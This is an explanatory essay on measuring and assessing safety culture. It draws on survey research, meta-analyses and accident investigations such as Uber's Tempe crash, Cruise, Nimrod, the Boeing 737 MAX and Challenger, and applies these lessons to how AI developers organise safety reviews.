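| Up-to-date hazard analysis | Revisions with dates that follow design changes and incidents | The team revises the analysis before using the detector in a new country |
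| Independent review | The reviewer's reporting line, and comments that changed the work | Someone outside the training team controls the test set |
| Reporting errors and near misses | Reports from all levels of staff, with replies | Staff report wrong labels and odd outputs even if they find them before release |
| Escalation | A case in which someone went over their manager's head without suffering for it | A labeller can contact the safety manager directly |
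| Change control | The team can rebuild an old version from its records | Records link each model to its images, labels, code and training settings |
| Control of suppliers | Inspection results and rejected deliveries | The team checks a random sample from its labelling contractor |
| Learning from events | Analyses of incidents, with later checks that the corrections worked | The team logs every use of the fallback and adds new failures to its tests |

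For every row, assessors need more evidence than a written procedure. They want to see a case in which people used it, preferably when doing so meant giving something up.

### A labelling error, from report to decision

Several of these practices could work together, as in this invented case. The pedestrian detector is a few weeks from launch, and a junior data engineer is looking through its false alarms on the test set, where it drew boxes but the labels show nobody. In several of the images, the detector correctly marked a person half hidden behind a parked van whom the labels had missed.

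This could be a serious problem. If the training images have the same fault, the network has learned to ignore people who are half hidden, and the test then gives it a better score for ignoring them.

The engineer mentions it in the team's chat, but nobody replies. Eight days later she files an anomaly report, which goes to the safety manager as well as her boss. Her boss answers that 98 per cent of the contractor's labels passed the company's checks, and suggests correcting the rest in the next version. The safety manager keeps the report open, because the other 2 per cent might be concentrated in the most dangerous scenes.

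An engineer from another team takes a random sample of 1,000 images that show parked vehicles and relabels them. Thirty contain a person the contractor missed. According to configuration records, 28 of those images came from batches labelled after November, when the contractor received a shorter set of instructions. The instructions were to draw a box around anyone "whose body is visible", which the labellers took to mean the whole body. The records also identify the other 60,000 images, out of 400,000, that were labelled under those instructions.

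The team corrects the test set first and calculates the scores again.

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden, old labels | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 5% |
| Half hidden, corrected labels | 1,150 | 127 | 11.0% | 5% |
| All pedestrians, old labels | 20,000 | 400 | 2.0% | 3% |
| All pedestrians, corrected labels | 20,150 | 487 | 2.4% | 3% |

The detector now fails its requirement for half-hidden people. It still passes the overall requirement, so the error would not have changed the result if the team had set only an overall limit.

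The project manager wants to launch on time and add a warning to the driver's manual. The safety manager objects that instructions to the user are the weakest protection, and that a driver may not see a half-hidden person in time either. The release board delays the launch by five weeks so that the team can correct the labels, retrain the detector and test it on new images. The minutes record the reasons, the project manager's objection and the name of the person who made the decision.

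A few months later, an assessor picks this report from the full list. The assessor can trace it through the records to the labelling instructions, the new scores, the requirement, the board's decision and the retrained model. The assessor interviews the junior engineer alone and asks whether anyone has treated her differently since. She says no, but explains that she used the chat first because she didn't know a labelling error could count as a safety anomaly. The assessor records a minor nonconformity for the eight-day delay. The company adds labelling errors to its training for new staff, and at the next visit the assessor checks whether more people have reported them.

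In a company with a poor safety culture, the records might look tidier. The engineer's boss would have closed the report the same afternoon as "within contractor tolerance", with the correct signature, and the test report would still show a miss rate of 4 per cent. An assessor who read only the documents would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, they would have to ask who had checked the boss's claim, or open some of the images.

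## Can safety culture be measured, and does it prevent accidents?

An assessor who visits a company for a few days may interview 20 people. With a survey, the assessor can question every employee and compare scores between teams or from year to year. These scores measure safety climate, which is what employees say about how their organisation treats safety. Groups with better scores tend to have somewhat fewer injuries, but there is much less evidence that scores predict rare disasters.

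### How researchers build and score a questionnaire

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a survey of American nuclear power stations. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Koves for INPO, the industry's own inspector. They began with 110 statements taken from INPO and IAEA guidance, earlier surveys and specialists in the industry. One was that the respondent isn't afraid to report a mistake to a supervisor. Staff rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or said they didn't know.

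The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds sets of statements that people tend to answer alike. In half of the responses, they found nine sets, including sets about management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and training quality. They dropped 50 statements that seemed confusing, repetitive or unrelated to the rest, and checked the remaining 60 on the other half of the responses. A site's score was the average of its employees' answers.

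An average describes a shared climate only if people broadly agree. One common check, for a single question, is

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the group's answers and σ² is the variance if everyone answered at random. With five possible answers, σ² is 2. Suppose that in a team of ten, five people answer 4 and five answer 2. The average is 3 and r_wg is 0.44, below the usual minimum of 0.70. A team in which everyone answers 3 has the same average and an r_wg of 1. The divided team may really have two climates, perhaps one for engineers and one for labellers, and an assessor who saw only the average would miss this.

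Results also depend on which statements a questionnaire includes. Nearly all the nuclear workers agreed that safety was their own responsibility, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, but their answers had little connection with plant performance. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 29 questionnaires, ranging from 3 to 69 statements. A common fault was asking how dangerous the job is. Roofers will rate their jobs as more dangerous than clerks will, however well their employers manage safety, so such questions make the link between safety climate and injuries look stronger than it is.

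A questionnaire can also be consistent without being informative. In the nuclear survey, the score for management commitment correlated at 0.98 with the overall score, and the scores for decision-making and communication correlated almost as strongly. Staff may have been giving a general opinion of their plant, in which case the nine scores are little help in identifying which part of its culture is weak.

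### Interviews, observation and event records

Interviews can explain survey answers. If 80 per cent of staff say in a survey that they feel free to report errors, an interviewer can ask about the last error they reported and what happened next. Researchers can also observe staff, but people may behave better while someone is watching.

These methods don't always agree. Norway's rail administration used both a questionnaire and interviews in 2010. Rolfsen (2017) reports in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* that the results differed, and argues that questionnaires alone are insufficient. The administration put a lot of effort into improvements, but the 2011 follow-up suggested that these efforts suffered from the same kinds of organisational weakness they were meant to fix. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear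 power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reports that a specialised scale used at an American nuclear plant failed to distinguish between groups of staff that researchers expected to differ.

Event records show what happened rather than what people think, but they include only the events that somebody reports. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline. A company with a poor safety climate can therefore have excellent injury figures.

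### Do better scores go with fewer injuries?

The best-known meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) of the link between safety climate and accidents or injuries are by Sharon Clarke (2006), Michael Christian and colleagues (2009), and Beus and colleagues. In the table, a negative correlation means that better climates go with fewer accidents or injuries. Some results compare individuals' opinions of the climate with their own injuries, while others compare the shared opinion of a work group or site with its injury record.

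| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Evidence pooled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Accidents before the survey | 25 studies | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Accidents after the survey | 6 studies | −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals, any order | 27 results, 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups, any order | 13 results, 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals, injuries before the survey | 32 results, 16,011 people | −0.16 |
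| Beus and colleagues | Groups, injuries before the survey | 10 results, 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups, injuries after the survey | 11 results, about 450 groups | −0.24 |

These are modest links. At a correlation of −0.24, if you picked two groups at random, the one with the better climate would have fewer injuries about 58 per cent of the time. At −0.39, it would be about 63 per cent. (Both figures assume that scores and injuries follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of injuries.)

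The order of events matters because an accident can lower people's opinion of their company's safety. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a group's safety climate at least as well as climate predicted future injuries. Clarke found a stronger link when the survey came first, but she combined results for individuals and groups. In both analyses, the link remained when researchers measured climate before the injuries, so the effect of accidents on opinion can't explain the whole link.

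The link also varies widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18. The correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries, with a correlation of −0.30.

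Another concern is that cheerful people might both praise their employer and forget their injuries. Christian and colleagues found little sign of this. Group climate was more strongly linked to injuries in medical and official records (−0.42) than to injuries workers reported themselves (−0.21), although the second figure comes from only two studies. A bigger weakness is that only 12 of their 90 studies followed workplaces over time.

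Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) used 203 samples, with 186,440 people in total, to examine how the demands of a job and the support available to workers affect burnout, engagement and safety. A supportive environment, which included safety climate, was the kind of support that most consistently explained all three across industries. The four analyses draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

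*How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls safety climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes". That fairly describes the average result for workplace injuries, but it doesn't show that improving the climate prevents them. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, described by Morrow and colleagues, a group's safety climate predicted its members' motivation, which influenced how safely they worked. Safe working predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate itself didn't. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) also found that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents was less clear than people usually assume.

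The best evidence of cause and effect comes from experiments. In Dov Zohar's 2002 experiment at an equipment-maintenance plant, some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often their workers remembered discussing safety with them, and the supervisors' managers saw it too. These supervisors' groups had fewer minor injuries and better safety climate scores than groups whose supervisors got no feedback. This suggests that managers can prevent minor injuries by showing that they care about safety, although it doesn't prove that the improved climate prevented the injuries.

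### Minor injuries and rare disasters

Workers can avoid many minor injuries by wearing gloves or taking more time. Disasters usually involve design, maintenance and decisions by people far from the scene, so measures that prevent minor injuries may not prevent disasters.

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) studied a chemical manufacturer, whose worst accidents could harm people outside the plant. They compared survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites with records of spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey. Sites where staff said routine housekeeping was good had fewer moderately serious environmental incidents both before (−0.28) and after (−0.42) the survey.

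Most of the survey's 12 statements showed no clear link to incidents. For environmental incidents, only seven of 96 correlations were statistically significant, and about five would be expected by chance. The housekeeping result is more convincing than that count suggests, because it held for incidents both before and after the survey, and for fires. But the researchers had to leave out the company's worst category of incident, which included property damage of more than $150,000, because such incidents were so rare.

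That problem would remain in a much larger study. Suppose half of all plants have a good safety culture, and that this halves their chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 a year to one in 2,000. Researchers would need to observe about 68 disasters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 1,400 years with 63 plants. They therefore study less serious events instead, and have to assume that these have the same causes as disasters.

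### The study of American nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues used substitute measures that were more closely related to disasters than minor injuries such as cut fingers are. In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take part, and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of those operating in the country. They then compared each site's score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and in 2011. Six of those measures are listed below.

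| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Accidents to staff | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Not statistically significant.

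Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, and all 13 were in the expected direction. That is far more than chance would produce, even though many of the measures overlap. The size of each correlation is uncertain. With 63 sites, a measured correlation of −0.37 is compatible with a true value from about −0.13 to −0.57.

Accidents to staff were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. Falls and similar injuries may have little to do with how carefully a plant runs its reactor, so an assessor shouldn't treat a low injury rate as evidence that the reactor is safe.

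The study doesn't show that culture caused the better performance. A plant with old equipment might have more shutdowns and unhappier staff for years, which would produce a link in both 2010 and 2011. Some of the other measures were based on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who may have formed the same impression of a plant as its employees. Morrow and colleagues also say that no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. None of the plants had a disaster, so the study couldn't test whether the survey would predict one.

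### The Snorre Alpha blowout

A survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform operated by Statoil, preceded a near-disaster. In November 2004, the crew lost control of a well. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe how gas surrounded the platform but didn't ignite. Most of the crew left by helicopter, while about 35 people stayed to stop the leak. They needed power to mix and pump heavy drilling mud into the well, but the safety procedures had cut the main supply, so they broke several safety regulations to restore it.

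Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares a 2003 survey of safety culture on a platform with the reports of two later investigations. The survey's results were favourable. The investigation by Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found that people had failed to follow procedures, assessed risks badly and involved managers too little.

The survey was done before the accident, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. The investigators knew about the blowout and were looking for faults, and they might have found some of the same ones on platforms that never had an accident. The case shows that an organisation can score well despite serious failings, so an assessor can't rely on the score alone. A single case can't establish how often favourable surveys are wrong.

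The crew's response is also hard to score. A questionnaire that measured obedience to procedures would give them a lower score for restoring the power, even though doing so helped them save the platform. Reason's idea of a flexible culture, in which authority passes to the people with the expertise, fits what they did much better.

### Do surveys measure culture at all?

Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch safety researcher, argued in reviews published in 2000 and 2007 that the field lacked an agreed theory of safety culture and that questionnaires hadn't reached its core. He drew on Edgar Schein's model of organisational culture, which has three layers. The outer layer is what visitors can see, such as posters and protective clothing. Beneath it are the values people say they hold, and at the core are assumptions so familiar that nobody mentions them. For example, engineers who assume that a launch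 date never moves may still sincerely agree that safety comes first, and a questionnaire would record only that agreement.

Researchers who use surveys can answer that a measure doesn't have to explain culture to be useful, just as a thermometer can show that a patient is ill without showing why. This is a reasonable defence of treating a poor score as a warning, but a weaker one of treating a good score as reassurance. At Snorre Alpha, the survey results were good despite underlying safety problems.

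Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more political criticism in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She objected to treating culture as a set of attitudes that managers can adjust to prevent accidents. She argued that this often directs attention to the people with the least authority and away from conflicts of interest and unequal power. If a company rewards speed and gives nobody the power to delay a launch, better attitudes among its junior staff won't change much.

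The survey results partly support Silbey's criticism. In the nuclear study, employees' sense of personal responsibility had almost no predictive value, while their view of management was among the better predictors both there and in Beus and colleagues' analysis. But the results also suggest a reply, because surveys can include questions about managers, budgets and the freedom to object. INSAG's original account of safety culture also put management's duties before those of individual staff. Silbey's criticism therefore applies most strongly to surveys that consist mainly of questions about the workers themselves.

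### Can good organisation make dangerous systems safe?

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought that some systems would have accidents however well people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems such as nuclear power stations are especially dangerous because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody expected. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop a failure from spreading.

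Perrow argued that unexpected interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Operators need freedom to investigate unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires them to follow central orders quickly and exactly, and an organisation can't fully meet both needs. Extra safety devices may not help either, because they add parts that can interact.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to avoid accidents despite doing hazardous work. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. On the carriers, they found the kind of flexible culture that Reason later described, with a strict hierarchy for routine work that loosened at busy times. These organisations also trained constantly, had people check each other's work and paid close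 attention to small errors. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, although there had been no accidental nuclear explosion, which seems to favour the high-reliability view. He found a series of near misses, some made worse by safety devices, and evidence that organisations had hidden or misinterpreted their errors.

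The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its studies can't show how many others used the same practices and failed. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because he can describe any safe period as one in which the accident hasn't happened yet. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perrow said accidents are inevitable in some systems, not that they are frequent, and the Berkeley researchers didn't claim that good organisation could prevent every accident.

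Part of the disagreement is about whether the systems studied were tightly coupled. An aircraft carrier can send a plane round for another landing attempt, or stop deck operations altogether. Good organisation works better when people have time to act, so designers can help by building in safe ways to stop.

### Scoring an AI developer's culture

Most research on safety climate is about injuries to the people who fill in the questionnaire. An AI developer's mistakes are more likely to harm its customers or strangers, so the chemical and nuclear studies are better guides than the injury studies. A survey for machine-learning staff would need its own statements, such as "My company would delay a launch if a model failed a safety test." Researchers would also have to repeat the steps above, from factor analysis to checking scores against later events.

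Comparing frontier AI developers with each other would not show whether safety culture prevents accidents, because there are too few of them. With six companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.81 to be statistically significant, which is far stronger than anything in the injury research. A large developer could instead survey 60 of its own teams, then count how many safety reviews each team skipped over the following year, or how many serious faults others found in the team's models after release. Someone outside the teams should do the counting, because otherwise the teams that hide their problems will look best.

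Until somebody has done that work, an assessor has no basis for setting a pass mark. Survey results are still useful for deciding where to look. If the team that tests models gives managers 2 out of 5 for listening to bad news, while the managers give themselves 4.5, the assessor should interview the testers and read their reports. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes a similar combination of survey, manager interviews and staff focus groups, used over six years. The assessor should also find out who can stop a training run or withdraw a model, and how long it takes, since neither Perrow nor the Berkeley group would expect good attitudes to be enough if nobody can stop the system.

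If certification depended on the survey score, managers would have a reason to coach their staff, and employees who own shares in the company would have a reason to give higher ratings. The assessor should therefore run the survey independently, protect respondents' anonymity and report how many people didn't answer. If the least satisfied employees are the most afraid to answer, the average will be too high. In the nuclear study, just over half of those invited didn't respond.

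## What have accident investigations found about organisations, and do the findings apply to AI?

Disasters are so rare that researchers can learn little about them from surveys. Accident investigators start with a disaster and work out which decisions led to it. They can often see documents and question staff that researchers cannot. Two of the clearest investigations concern self-driving cars that used machine learning.

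### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

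The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 350 feet away. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each switch it ignored her previous positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The system recognised that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid emergency stops for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, and not to brake hard at all if that would only make a crash less severe.

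The employee had been streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture".

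The NTSB based that judgement on specific gaps. The group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. When a British test centre recreated the crash with a standard Volvo, the car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

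Each of these decisions removed a safeguard, until safety depended almost entirely on one person's attention. Decades of research had already shown that people are bad at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited the cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. Each car had two people aboard, the Volvo's automatic braking switched on, and a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away. Uber also set up a safety department separate from the developers and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It expected a full safety management system to take four to five years, but it agreed to sell the self-driving group in December 2020.

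### Cruise's collision and what it told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had more formal safety arrangements than Uber, including a safety management system and a written procedure for serious incidents. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her at about 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash, thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her.

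The taxi stopped, but then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make it safer, and hadn't detected her. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait for a remote employee's approval before moving after such a crash, or by keeping safety drivers in them.

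The fullest account of how the company responded is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They didn't interview the regulators or examine the safety of the cars, so the report is evidence about how Cruise communicated, not its engineering.

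That night, a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood showing that the taxi had moved. Shortly after midnight, communications staff who didn't know this drafted a statement telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. A video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 am. An engineer posted the news to colleagues at 3:45, but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. Senior managers were concentrating on proving to the media that another driver had caused the crash.

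More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators later that day. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the video and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation.

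The chief executive resigned and Cruise laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### Nimrod's safety case

Neither Uber nor Cruise needed an outside body to certify its driving software the way aviation authorities certify an airliner. Formal approval can fail too, as it did with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe.

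The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The government later asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. He concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

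In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that have little reason to look for hazards, and can easily treat the analysis as a way to document what they already know. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, yet gave the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ hadn't read BAE's reports, and sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting that accepted the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

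He wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases" rather than abolish them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a page from a safety consultancy, lists his principles for the document, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on paperwork. The requirement that it be home-grown addresses one of the Nimrod's particular problems, since people who fly and repair an aircraft are more likely to know where it leaks. In 2010, the ministry created a new regulator for military aviation.

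### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went through one of the world's most demanding certification systems, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

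In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported on the crashes. Boeing had first designed MCAS to make small adjustments in rare conditions. It later gave the program much more power over the tail, but still let it act on data from a single sensor. In assessing the danger, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing didn't share this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

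Boeing expected pilots to cope with the failure, so the company rated it as less than catastrophic, which made a design with one sensor easier to accept. A wrong assumption about how people will react can therefore undermine everything based on it. The car industry's controllability rating depends on the same kind of judgement.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

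The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. Congress tightened the rules on delegation and ordered an expert panel to examine the safety culture at Boeing and other companies that do delegated work. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and published its report in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees were confused about the company's safety management system and which of several channels to use to report a problem. Boeing had reorganised the delegated work to make interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

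The review panel began work in 2023 and reported shortly after an accident in January 2024, when the cover over an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. Since the panel started before the accident, it wasn't simply looking for an explanation of it. Its findings show that a company can write new safety procedures after a disaster without most of its staff understanding them, but the timing doesn't show that the weaknesses it described caused the accident.

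### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger is the most influential explanation of how competent people come to accept growing danger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the engineers, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them.

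After years studying the records, Vaughan concluded that engineers had gradually come to accept more O-ring damage as normal, whereas a common interpretation was that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Hot gas had damaged an O-ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design wasn't supposed to allow any damage. Engineers investigated, concluded that there was still a safety margin and formally accepted the risk. The next flight came back safely, and when more damage appeared, they repeated the process.

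Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. It happened through official reviews in which people mostly obeyed the rules, so an auditor who checked only whether NASA followed its procedures might have found little wrong.

The successful flights were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about one in eight per flight. The engineers who opposed the launch had few cold-weather flights to draw on, and managers wrongly treated that lack of data as a reason to launch rather than to wait.

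Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. Her account fits the years of accepted damage well, but his objection has some merit for the evening before the launch, when the engineers recognised the danger and people with more authority overruled them. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating foam that broke off during launch as a maintenance problem. Vaughan's book had been available for seven years, so naming the pattern isn't enough to stop it.

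### Two attempts to apply these lessons to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers are repeating mistakes that safety researchers have understood for decades. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They describe six lessons.

| Lesson | Example from the past | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Treating benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
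| Incentives favour growth and speed | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Soviet pressure to build reactors quickly | Releasing test versions that others come to rely on |
| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, which changed a risk model after it gave an unwelcome result | Sending research on harms through the legal department |
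| Safe parts don't add up to a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters around a model |
| Blame moves down to operators | Uber in Tempe | Expecting a user to catch the model's errors |

The Uber employee was the only person prosecuted for the Tempe crash, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Kroll and colleagues call people in her position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a larger system fails. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that reducing operator error requires changing the operator's working environment. Uber did this when it put a second person back in the car. The employee ignored her main duty, but Uber could have predicted that some drivers would.

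The paper uses historical examples as illustrations, and some are oversimplified. For example, Kroll and colleagues write that investigators of Chernobyl found that the operators had not deviated from procedure, but INSAG-7 cleared the operators of only some of their supposed violations.

Their most useful warning, which follows Silbey, is that managers shouldn't treat safety culture as something they can install like an operating system. For example, in experiments with teams, appointed critics had little effect when everyone knew they were only playing a role. Permission to object also achieves little unless the company has decided in advance that certain objections will stop the work.

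Kroll and colleagues give an example of such a decision, the "error budget" that engineers use to keep large websites running. If a company promises that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has failed for that long, the company holds back new features. Managers can override the rule, but the company makes this deliberately difficult and they have to explain it afterwards. The rule works partly because the company loses money when its website is down. When somebody else bears the harm, Kroll and colleagues expect outside pressure, such as regulation, to be necessary.

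Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, concentrate on the companies that build the most capable models. They identify four mechanisms behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and argue that all four are present in AI development:

- **Production pressure** shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait. AI companies are racing each other, and governments are racing too.
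- **False assurance from past success** turns the absence of disaster into evidence of safety. Developers may treat good benchmark results and trouble-free releases in this way.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from reaching decision-makers because work is divided between departments. Safety researchers and product managers often work in separate teams.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** leaves companies checking themselves. AI developers write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies.

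The crashes described above fit these headings fairly well. Uber cut its crews to run more cars, the people analysing the Nimrod took reassurance from its record, the Cruise contractor's photographs didn't reach the staff drafting the press statement, and Boeing employees did the FAA's work.

Barkett and colleagues recommend letting safety staff delay a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to release models in stages, each requiring new evidence of safety. At NASA, by contrast, a launch went ahead unless somebody could prove it was dangerous.

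### How far does the analogy go?

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how these mechanisms work, but not how often they lead to disaster. They chose disasters that had been thoroughly investigated. Many organisations that never have a disaster may also be in a hurry, reassured by past success and poor at passing on warnings.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that 90 per cent of organisations that suffer a disaster had all four mechanisms beforehand. If 80 per cent of organisations that avoid disaster also have them, an assessor who finds them in a company should multiply the odds of disaster by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If only 10 per cent of the safe organisations have them, the assessor should multiply the odds by nine. Studying disasters can reveal the 90 per cent figure, but not how many safe organisations have the same mechanisms.

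Studies that include organisations without disasters, such as the survey of American nuclear plants, help to fill this gap, but they rely on less serious events. Hindsight is another problem, because a warning looks clearer to investigators who know about the accident than it did to people at the time, who may have had hundreds of others to consider.

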